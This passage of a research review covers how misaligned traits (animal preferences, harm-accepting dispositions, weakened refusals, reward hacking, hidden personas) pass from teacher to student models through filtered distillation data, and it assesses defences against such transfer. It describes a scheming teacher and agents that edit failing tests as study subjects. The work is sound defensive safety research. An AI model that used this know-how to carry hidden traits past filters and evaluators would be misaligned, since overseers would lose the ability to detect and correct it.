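The student's vector became more similar to the teacher's during training, while the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector from its activations but kept the prompt, the numbers it generated passed on almost none of the preference. Adding the vector without the prompt produced numbers that did pass it on. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model also produced the preference, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the student's preference.

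These results suggest an explanation for how training on numbers can give a student a liking for cats. A vector that makes a model talk about cats also has small, meaningless effects on everything else the model writes, including numbers. Filtering out the talk of cats leaves the effects on the numbers. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, which also makes it like cats. Divergence tokens are plausibly those where the vector's effect was large enough to change the teacher's most likely token.

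The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that those that transferred well were mostly those whose vectors could steer the original model directly. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer well, and their vectors did not steer the model. Student models also learned random vectors, but their preferences did not visibly change. In a given model, cheating or deception might transfer well, like the preference for cats, or poorly, like the preference for raccoons. A developer can test this by trying to steer the model towards cheating or deception.

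In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the student's vector did not fully reproduce the preference, and removing the vector did not fully eliminate the preference. The work also focuses on simple traits that a short system prompt can induce. A conditional habit, such as cheating only when a test contradicts the specification, is harder to represent as one constant vector.

### Correct answers to ordinary questions

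Developers don't usually distil from random numbers. *Imprinting* used correct answers to science and engineering questions, and most of its students belonged to a different model family from their teacher. The researchers made two teachers from Qwen3-32B by training each on the same 22 short scenarios, but with different endings. In one scenario, a change carries a two per cent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat the risk as low enough to proceed.

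They tested both teachers on ManagerBench, a set of workplace scenarios in which an agent has to choose between achieving its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. Neither teacher had changed significantly in general ability or in its tendency to comply with harmful requests.

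The teachers then answered questions from a pool of 16,364, and the researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. Each student therefore trained on correct solutions to the same questions, and the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often the students avoided harm.

| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
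|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The gap between the last two columns is 27.7 percentage points for Qwen, 15.2 for Ministral and 23.5 for Granite. The teachers were 31.4 points apart, so the students inherited a large part of the difference. When the researchers retrained two of the students with new random seeds, the gap varied but never fell below 16.7 points.

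A before-and-after test would have missed the harm-accepting teacher's influence on two of the students, Ministral and Granite. Both avoided harm slightly more often after learning from it than before. The influence is visible only in comparison with the original teacher's students, which improved much more.

The harm-avoiding disposition also transferred, which is encouraging for a developer who has a cautious teacher, but it made the students less pragmatic. ManagerBench includes control scenarios in which only property is at risk and the agent should carry on with its task. Granite did so in 94.7% of them before training and in 81.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. Qwen fell from 93.5% to 85.4%, and Ministral from 97.8% to 92.7%. Some of what the students learned was therefore general caution rather than concern for people.

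The disposition was also fairly specific. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how often students complied with harmful requests, but it did affect which tools they used. When a misaligned tool had an openly harmful name, Qwen and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher used it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher did.

To find out what transmitted the disposition, the researchers compared the two teachers' predictions at every position in the answers. The predictions differed at about 2% of positions, called divergence tokens, which were often ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold". The researchers excluded these positions from the training loss and, for comparison, excluded the same number of other positions at random.

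| Student | Gap, nothing excluded | Gap, random positions excluded | Gap, divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

Accuracy on new questions did not change significantly, so a small fraction of the text carried a disproportionate share of the disposition. But much of the gap remained, unlike in the experiments with number sequences. In Qwen, excluding the divergence tokens narrowed the gap mainly by making the harm-avoiding teacher's student less careful, with its figure falling from 58.7% to 51.3%. The harm-accepting teacher's student hardly changed, rising from 31.0% to 31.7%, so the exclusion weakened the good influence but left the bad one in place.

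Training on the student's own text did not prevent transfer either. In an on-policy version with 6,943 questions, Granite students avoided harm in 33.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one. Qwen students avoided harm in 28.4% and 35.8%, respectively. With the original teacher, Qwen students avoided harm in 35.5% of scenarios, so switching to the harm-avoiding teacher's scores made almost no difference.

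The results were weaker when the researchers repeated the main experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. The gap was 13.6 points for Qwen, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite, and the researchers did not isolate the cause. Transfer between model families is possible but hard to predict for a new pair.

### The teacher's text and the teacher's scores

When a student learns from a teacher's text, the same model supplies both the examples and the target. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made misaligned teachers by fine-tuning models on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice or bad critiques of sports plans. A student that started from the same original model then either trained on the teacher's text, matched the teacher's full probabilities on that text, or wrote its own answers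 for the teacher to score. For the first two methods, another model removed any misaligned answers from the text.

The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the student. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

| Training method | Prompts on a broad range of topics | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
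| Teacher's full probabilities on its text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Student's own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Full probabilities carry more information about the teacher than sampled words, so it makes sense that they transferred more misalignment. The on-policy result is more surprising, because the student never trained on text the teacher had written. The student might have occasionally written misaligned answers that the teacher's scores then reinforced. To test this, the researchers discarded misaligned answers before each update, which removed 15–20% of the student's attempts. After three rounds of training, the student was as misaligned as it was without the filter.

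Training on mathematics transferred much less misalignment than training on the broader prompts, although the students saw 7,500 mathematics examples per round and only 1,200 of the others. Students may have learned some of the extra misalignment from the content of the broader answers, since a filtered answer to a health question can still reveal the teacher's attitude to risk, while a solution to an equation has little room to do so. However, even mathematics raised the rate of misaligned answers to several times the original model's. In a related test, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the dataset's reference solutions, which the teacher had not written, still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

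The teacher's probabilities also influenced the student much more than the source of the text did. With Qwen3-14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced a student that gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when the teacher had also written the training answers, and 51.7% when a model misaligned on sports summaries had answered the same prompts. When the sports model was the teacher, the rates on the same two sets of answers were 12.8% and 16.4%. A developer therefore gains little by having a trusted model write the text if the untrusted teacher still supplies the probabilities.

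The same methods also restored misaligned students almost to the original models' level of alignment when the teacher was aligned, even though the training data was not specifically about safety. Askin and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

### How much of a fault passes on

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) varied how unsafe the teacher was. They weakened the refusals of two chat models by steering their activations away from the direction associated with refusing. Each teacher answered harmless questions from a set of 1,000, and the researchers trained a student that started from the same model on those answers. They then gave the teacher and the student 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often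 each gave an unsafe answer.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The paper summarises this as a transfer ratio,

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\alpha} - S_0}{T_{\alpha} - T_0},$$

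where $T_\alpha$ and $S_\alpha$ are the unsafe-answer rates of the teacher and its student at steering strength $\alpha$. For Qwen at the highest strength, $\tau = (60-6)/(92-4) \approx 0.61$. The Qwen ratio rose steadily from about a third, whereas Llama-2 students remained almost as safe as the control until their teacher was unsafe nearly all the time, and then $\tau$ jumped to between 0.25 and 0.32.

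Konig and colleagues think that Llama-2's stronger safety training produced the threshold. This is possible. However, the threshold's position is uncertain because the experiment used one student per setting and only 100 harmful requests. At the highest steering strength, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were incoherent. The experiment did not include a control teacher steered in a random direction, which could have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher weakens its student's refusals. Still, students of unsteered teachers remained safe after training on answers to the same questions, so harmless training data alone did not cause the loss of safety.

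### What strengthens or weakens transfer

Whether the teacher and student start from the same model has the clearest effect on transfer. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one, even when they chose the number sequences that the student associated most strongly with the trait. Blank and colleagues found a likely reason. Steering a model towards a trait helped it predict numbers generated by a copy of itself with that trait, but steering OLMo-3-7B in the same way made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

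Using a student model unrelated to the teacher gives less protection when the data consist of ordinary language. The *Imprinting* students learned from explanations in English, as did the students of the deletion-biased agents. Such text can express a disposition through emphasis and word choice that different models interpret alike, whereas the link between a number and an owl is specific to one set of weights.

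Transfer also depends on how far training has moved the teacher from the weights it and the student both started with. In Zhang and Chen's digit networks, students at first learned more as this distance grew, because the signal became stronger. Beyond some distance they learned less, because many different weight changes could then produce the same outputs. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning moves a frontier model that far.

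How the student is trained can determine whether it acquires a trait. Blank and colleagues found that animal preferences transferred when they trained a small add-on to the weights, but training all the weights produced no transfer in any of three models. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, produced transfer, while plain gradient descent did not, apparently because a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal. Other researchers report transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, a result Blank and colleagues could not reproduce.

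Data can carry a trait even when a student trained on them shows no sign of it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, two Llama-3 students hardly changed their favourite animal under the standard training recipe, although the search could still recover the teacher's prompt from the same data. The preference appeared when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into activations. A developer who clears a dataset by testing one student may therefore get a different result after changing a routine training setting.

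## Passing on skills while blocking unwanted traits

A developer could block every unwanted trait by not training the student at all, so judging a defence takes two measurements: how much skill the student gains and how much of the trait it absorbs. Let $s$ be the student's score on the skill and $r$ the rate at which it shows the trait. The subscript 0 marks the student before training, and "plain" marks a student trained on the same data by ordinary distillation. The shares of the two gains that remain under a defence are

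$$K_{\text{skill}} = \frac{s - s_0}{s_{\text{plain}} - s_0}, \qquad K_{\text{trait}} = \frac{r - r_0}{r_{\text{plain}} - r_0}.$$

A perfect defence has $K_{\text{skill}} = 1$ and $K_{\text{trait}} = 0$.

Prasanna and colleagues measured both quantities in their "distillation for capabilities" experiments, which used a Qwen teacher and a Llama student. They told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved owls, wolves or elephants, and this preference stood in for misalignment. They discarded every answer that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, and any that a judge model flagged. Answers to chat questions made up 60% of the data, because the olympiad mathematics alone passed on too little of the preference to study.

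After one pass through 16,000 examples, the student's accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 40% to about 77%. The student also named the teacher's animal as its favourite 34% of the time, up from 1%. Roughly 15% of the gain in mathematics came from learning to put the answer in the required tags, but this held under every defence, so it does not affect the comparison. The table gives averages over the three animals and the two shares calculated from those averages.

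| Training data | Names the animal | Mathematics accuracy | $K_{\text{trait}}$ | $K_{\text{skill}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, once each | 34% | 77% | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2% | About the same | 0.03 | About 1 |
| Questions paraphrased | 22% | 78% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Answers paraphrased in chunks | 11% | 73% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% | 0.12 | 0.35 |

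### Repeating, rewording and diluting the data

Repeating examples gave the best result in the table. The researchers kept the total number of presentations at 16,000 and varied the number of different examples from 16,000 down to 1,000. When the student saw each example 8 or 16 times, its preference for the animal rose at first and then declined.

Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student shown the same texts repeatedly memorises their wording instead of learning the faint pattern behind it. This fits how the loss works, because once a student predicts a text almost perfectly, further training on it hardly changes the weights, and the small changes towards the trait stop accumulating. Memorisation does not explain why the preference later fell, and the researchers consider the mechanism unclear.

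The skill in this experiment may also have been unusually easy to pass on. A random 1,000 examples contain only about 400 olympiad solutions, which is very little material for learning new mathematics. The student adopted the teacher's long, self-correcting style of reasoning early in training, and may mainly have learned to apply that style to mathematics it already knew. A skill that takes tens of thousands of varied demonstrations to teach might not transfer if the training set were cut to 1,000.

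The student model itself paraphrased the data before training. When it rewrote whole solutions, it often shortened them and lost much of the reasoning that made them useful. Rewriting a few paragraphs at a time reduced this problem. Rewording only the questions avoided it entirely because the teacher's solutions stayed intact, but most of the preference remained. It is surprising that this helped at all. The teacher's telltale word choices may depend on the exact text before them, so they carry less information after a reworded question.

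The researchers also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's data with answers from the original student. This reduced the preference but also reduced the gain in mathematics, and the trade-off was no better than with the teacher's data alone.

### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait during training so that the model does not adopt it as its default. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. They added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every example and removed it after training. The trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

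Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait unsurprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model gives the first word of a Spanish answer probability $p = 0.01$ under an ordinary prompt and $p = 0.95$ under the Spanish prompt (both numbers are invented). The text loss pushes up that word's score in proportion to $1 - p$, so the push is 0.99 without the Spanish prompt and 0.05 with it. The prompt does not make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

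Two of their experiments support this account. In one, a prompt worded much like an effective one, but with no mention of the bad behaviour, did not work. In the other, the researchers invented an association between a name and a trait, and a prompt that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts that best elicited a behaviour before training were usually the best at inoculating against it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. But changing a single word could matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattering users about wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

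For the animal preference, Prasanna and colleagues compared six training prompts. One was an ordinary assistant prompt, and another was meaningless Latin filler. The other four came progressively closer to the trait. The first said the model loves animals in general, the second said it loves a fictional owl called Hedwig, the third was the word "owl" three times, and the fourth was "You love owls. They are your favorite animal." The choice of prompt made little difference to the gain in mathematics. The preference fell as the prompt identified the trait more specifically, and the vaguer prompts failed to suppress it. The Latin filler is a useful control because it tests whether changing the prompt between training and testing is enough to make a student lose the preference.

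A developer with an untrusted teacher does not know what to write in the prompt. If they knew that the teacher secretly favoured one company's products, for example, they could test for that directly. The problem may be less severe for some kinds of misalignment than for a love of owls. Tan and colleagues used a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that each taught a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code. Each dataset had made models broadly misaligned, and the prompt greatly reduced this in all three. It even worked for a dataset of odd tastes in art and music, which are not evil in themselves. But the misaligned models had become recognisably villainous. A polite and helpful teacher that wants to preserve its own influence might have little in common with the character that this prompt evokes.

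Inoculation prompting also requires a student that can act out the trait on request. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three cases where the student could not: a new cipher, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and flattery in a base model that did not reliably follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases. The last case is a concern for Greenblatt's proposal, because his preferred student is a base model.

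Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small add-on to the weights. They train the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, freeze it while training a second one on the task, and then remove the first. This suppressed the trait in all three cases. The developer needs examples of the trait instead of a prompt that elicits it, so they must still know which trait to block.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

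Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find the trait from the student's weights. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks and train a separate copy of the student on each. If the teacher's trait leaks into everything it writes, it should change every copy in much the same way, whereas the skills learned should differ from task to task. With $\Delta_j$ as the weight change from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ as the average change and $S$ as the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

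$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}.$$

For example, suppose three datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 in the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so a simple average mostly reflects the skill. The variance is 0.02 for the trait and about 10.7 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the trait dominates.

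The developer can exaggerate this direction in the student to see what it does, then remove it. In tests on seven tasks, the method recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. The method always returns some direction, which may not correspond to a harmful trait, since a harmless habit such as writing short sentences would also be consistent across a teacher's datasets. It is also designed for students that share the teacher's base model, but Prasanna and colleagues' student had a different one.

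### Holding the student near its starting point

Egan and colleagues describe all earlier defences as requiring knowledge of the trait, but repetition and paraphrasing do not, and neither does penalising the student for moving away from its starting checkpoint. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add such a penalty to the text loss:

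$$L(t) = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\,T^2 \sum_k D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_0(\cdot \mid c_k)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid c_k)\right).$$

Here $p_0$ is the original student, $p$ is the student in training, and $c_k$ is the text before token $k$ of the teacher's answer. The researchers, who call this method liminal training, flatten both sets of probabilities with a temperature $T$ of 2. Training progress $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over three passes through the data. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first pass, then falls steadily to zero as $1.5(1-t)$.

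Experiments tested liminal training on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each student learned school mathematics from a copy of itself that had a favourite animal. Averaged over the models, plain distillation raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.32 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. Mathematics performance improved by 23.0 points with plain distillation and 22.2 with liminal training. That gives a $K_{\text{trait}}$ of 0.26 and a $K_{\text{skill}}$ of 0.97, but results varied widely between models. A Gemma student's preference still rose by 4.14 points, compared with 13.32 under plain distillation, and a Llama student lost 7.3 points of its gain in mathematics. Rewording the questions and freezing the early layers of the network both gave less consistent results.

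The timing of the penalty made a big difference in a second experiment, where the teacher wrote all its mathematical reasoning in French. The researchers then gave the student English prompts.

| Penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then fading out | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

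Before training, the student scored 29.3% in mathematics, and the language detector classified 5.5% of its answers as French. A penalty in the first pass therefore blocked nearly all of the French while keeping about nine tenths of the gain in mathematics. Applying it only in the last pass was worse on both measures, probably because the student had already started answering in French.

Riché and colleagues had less success with a KL penalty. In their nine setups, it performed worst overall of the four established defences they tried, even when they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each setup. But they kept the penalty constant and compared the models on unrelated text instead of on the training answers, and their data displayed the unwanted trait openly. They object that such a penalty restricts everything the student learns outside the task, good or bad. A developer that wants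 a generally capable agent would have to accept that restriction or relax the penalty.

### Traits that return in the right context

The main criticism of these defences is that a trait can disappear from standard tests but still appear in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The researchers applied common remedies, confirmed that the models passed the usual tests, and then changed the test prompts to resemble the training data.

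In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave one 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and zero for one bored on a road trip.

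The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat in various proportions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. Training on harmless chat after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

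Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 examples, all in a distinctive format, in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" removed this effect almost entirely in most runs, as long as the system prompt was empty at test time. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some runs, the Hitler persona also returned with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" and with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, only close variants of that prompt brought the persona back.

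Dubiński and colleagues explain this by dividing what a model learns into a general shift in behaviour and habits tied to particular contexts. Both reduce the training loss, and the remedies mostly remove the general shift.

Training data closer to what the model itself would write reduced the problem in some cases. GPT-4.1 was trained under an inoculation prompt to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When given that prompt again, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if a Qwen model had. In a DeepSeek model trained on Qwen's answers, including Qwen's written reasoning in the data reduced the rate from 18.4% in the basic version of the experiment to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user had asked for a wrong answer. These differences may help explain why Anthropic has had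 more success with the method. According to Riché and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers reported that the method cut misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, where models reason before writing their own attempts.

Prasanna and colleagues tested every student under the same generic assistant prompt, so the criticism applies to their inoculated students. A student trained under "You love owls" may well prefer owls again under that prompt, and possibly under one about Hedwig. The criticism is weaker for repetition, paraphrasing and the KL penalty, because these do not attach the trait to a special prompt. The filtered data also never openly showed the trait, whereas Dubiński and colleagues' data showed the bad behaviour in a recognisable setting. A student that has memorised 1,000 texts might still show its teacher's preference when a prompt closely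 resembles one of them, but Prasanna and colleagues did not test for this.

Real demonstrations from a cheating teacher would be more like the insecure code, because some cheats get past every filter. Dubiński and colleagues saw misalignment under the Python format with as little as 5% insecure code in the training mixture. A coding agent would encounter the context that triggers this behaviour in its ordinary work. A developer should therefore test the student on coding tasks in the format of the training data, since good behaviour in chat is weak evidence of good behaviour on those tasks.

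### Repairing inoculation

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) make the unwanted trait return less often by leaving some good examples uninoculated. They take a small set of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one (5% of the data in their main experiments) and repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training. These examples get varied ordinary prompts, and everything else gets the inoculation prompt. Across six setups, the models showed the unwanted trait less often than with standard inoculation when prompts did not ask for it, and on average they retained more of the wanted behaviour. Mistakenly treating a bad example as good increased the unwanted trait, but inoculating a good example did little harm.

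This method suits data with visible faults. In a subliminal dataset, no individual example shows the trait, so the developer cannot sort them. The developer could get clean examples from a trusted model, but only for tasks that model can do.

An inoculated model may still show the trait when a user types the training prompt. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the prompt with a new token that the developer teaches to the model and deletes before release. A Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when given the English prompt. With the new token, the rate was 0.1%. The token also worked against reward hacking, but failed against flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour behind an input users cannot reach rather than deleting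 it. An automated search with access to the weights found prompts that brought back part of the behaviour in two of the three models. They also report that Anthropic has used ordinary inoculation prompting in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### How well an animal preference stands in for a goal

Researchers can easily measure an animal preference with one-word questions, but the answers may not reflect a preference. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that the word "owl" may just have become more prominent in the student. They did not use misaligned teachers because the ones they trained had become too weak at mathematics to pass on much skill. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transfer misalignment through harmless data, so their results do not show whether liminal training would block that transfer.

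Liu and colleagues limited how far the student could move along a direction associated with a harmful trait. This cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task, but they had to identify the direction beforehand.

A goal may be harder to pass on than a favourite animal because it is more complicated. The preference for owls passed from Qwen to Llama, while the secret habits in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments on confession passed much less well to a student with a different base model. In this respect, the animal experiments may be a harsher test than real misalignment would be.

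Experiments with traits such as a liking for owls are much too easy in one respect, because a student model can lose that preference without getting worse at mathematics. Prasanna and colleagues attribute their success to the demonstrations showing the skill openly, whereas the trait has to pass unseen. Skill and trait may be harder to separate in a coding agent that pursues test scores and keeps trying repairs until the tests pass. A student needs that persistence to debug well, but it may also be part of why the teacher edits a test it cannot satisfy. Egan and colleagues assume that the task does not require the trait, so their guarantee would not cover such an agent.

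## Enforcing a stated constraint on the student

Some constraints are simple enough to write as a formula. For example, a race car must stay within 0.55 metres of the centre line, or two drones must never occupy the same position. A developer with such a formula can check the student against it, or use it to correct the student during training, rather than rely on the student to infer the constraint from demonstrations. A developer who can recognise dangerous situations but has no formula can bring in a second teacher to handle them.

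### A student simple enough to check

Proving that a neural network obeys a rule in every situation is usually impractical. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore distilled a network into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of threshold tests, such as whether a ball's horizontal position is below 12. Their algorithm, VIPER, has five steps.

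1. The teacher plays the game several times, and the developer records each state it reaches and the action it takes.
2. The developer draws a training set from these records, choosing states more often when a mistake there would be costly.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the training set.
4. The tree plays the game. The developer records the states it reaches, labels each with the action the teacher would have taken, and adds them to the records.
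5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the best tree.

Labelling the student's own states is an older idea, called DAgger, and it gives the student guidance after its own mistakes, much as on-policy distillation does. VIPER adds the weighting in step 2:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the future reward from following the teacher in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward from taking action $a$ first and then following the teacher. Suppose the teacher can expect 200 more points. If the ball is far away, the worst move might reduce this to 199, so the weight is 1. If the ball is about to land, the worst move might lose the game and all 200 points, so the weight is 200. The tree can then use its tests mainly to distinguish states where a mistake would lose many points. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed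 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node tree would never lose a simplified version of Pong, with a ball that bounces off three walls and a paddle. The state is five numbers: the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The tree and the physics are both linear within each region of the state space, so this claim can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities. The researchers gave its negation to Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying such a formula or proves that none exist.

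Z3 found a losing position, although the tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Adding one condition at the top of the tree fixed the problem, as did lengthening the paddle slightly. In each case, Z3 then proved in under five seconds that no losing position remained.

A proof of this kind is attractive when the teacher may be scheming, because it depends only on the finished tree and the rules of the game, so the teacher cannot hide a losing move from it. But the proof requires an accurate model of the world. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the real Atari game, so they could not prove that their 769-node tree never loses. They could only calculate how far the measurements could change before the tree chose a different action.

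Later researchers have extended the method to harder problems. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapted it to several agents acting together. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the networks that control teams of simulated drones into trees. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Of the 18 properties they checked, 16 held, and the estimated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below their limit of 1%.

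Farooq and Iqbal treat their trees as evidence about the original networks, which is weaker than a proof. The networks differ from the trees in about 2% of decisions. In simulations, the networks' results were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees', but a simulation can miss a rare failure, just as the Pong tests did. A developer that wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree itself. Even then, the collision figure relies on 1,000 simulated runs to estimate how the neighbouring drones behave.

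Bastani and colleagues repaired their tree by hand. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) automated the repair in *VESPA*. Their program calculates every state a tree could reach, as a set of boxes. When a box crosses the safety limit, the program traces it back ten steps and starts half of the new training episodes there. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this raised the average number of steps they could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with the 10 steps that Bastani and colleagues had proved safe.

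High scores were a poor guide to safety in those experiments. The researchers could not prove that any tree with a nearly perfect score was safe for the full 200 steps, and they could prove one safe for only 27. Passing the check proves that a tree is safe in the modelled environment, but a tree that fails may also be safe, because the boxes include some states it cannot reach.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow VIPER's deeper trees. Software can still check them, but only against rules that somebody has stated. A larger obstacle for a coding agent is that a tree of threshold tests on a few numbers cannot write software. A developer could use a verified tree for a narrow component, but the main student has to remain a neural network.

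### Correcting the student during training

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, kept the network and used the constraint during training. Their teacher, a planning program that drives a simulated race car, was capable but unsafe. It lapped the track in 5.171 seconds but broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 episodes.

The method requires a safety filter, which takes any proposed action and returns the closest one it can certify as safe. For the race car, an action counts as safe if, in a prediction 15 steps ahead, the car can then brake and steer towards the centre line without leaving the track.

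Let $x_i$ be a state in the training data, $u_i$ the teacher's action there and $\pi_\theta(x_i)$ the student's action. Let $\Pi_i$ be the filter's correction in that state. Training uses two losses:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - u_i \rVert^2,$$

$$\Phi(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - \Pi_i(\pi_\theta(x_i)) \rVert^2.$$

The student takes one gradient step to reduce $J$, which moves it towards the teacher. It then takes one or more steps to reduce $\Phi$, which move its own actions towards their safe versions. The filter recalculates the safe versions before each of these steps. The number of safety steps grows slowly during training, from one to eight in the racing experiment. After training, the student drives without the filter.

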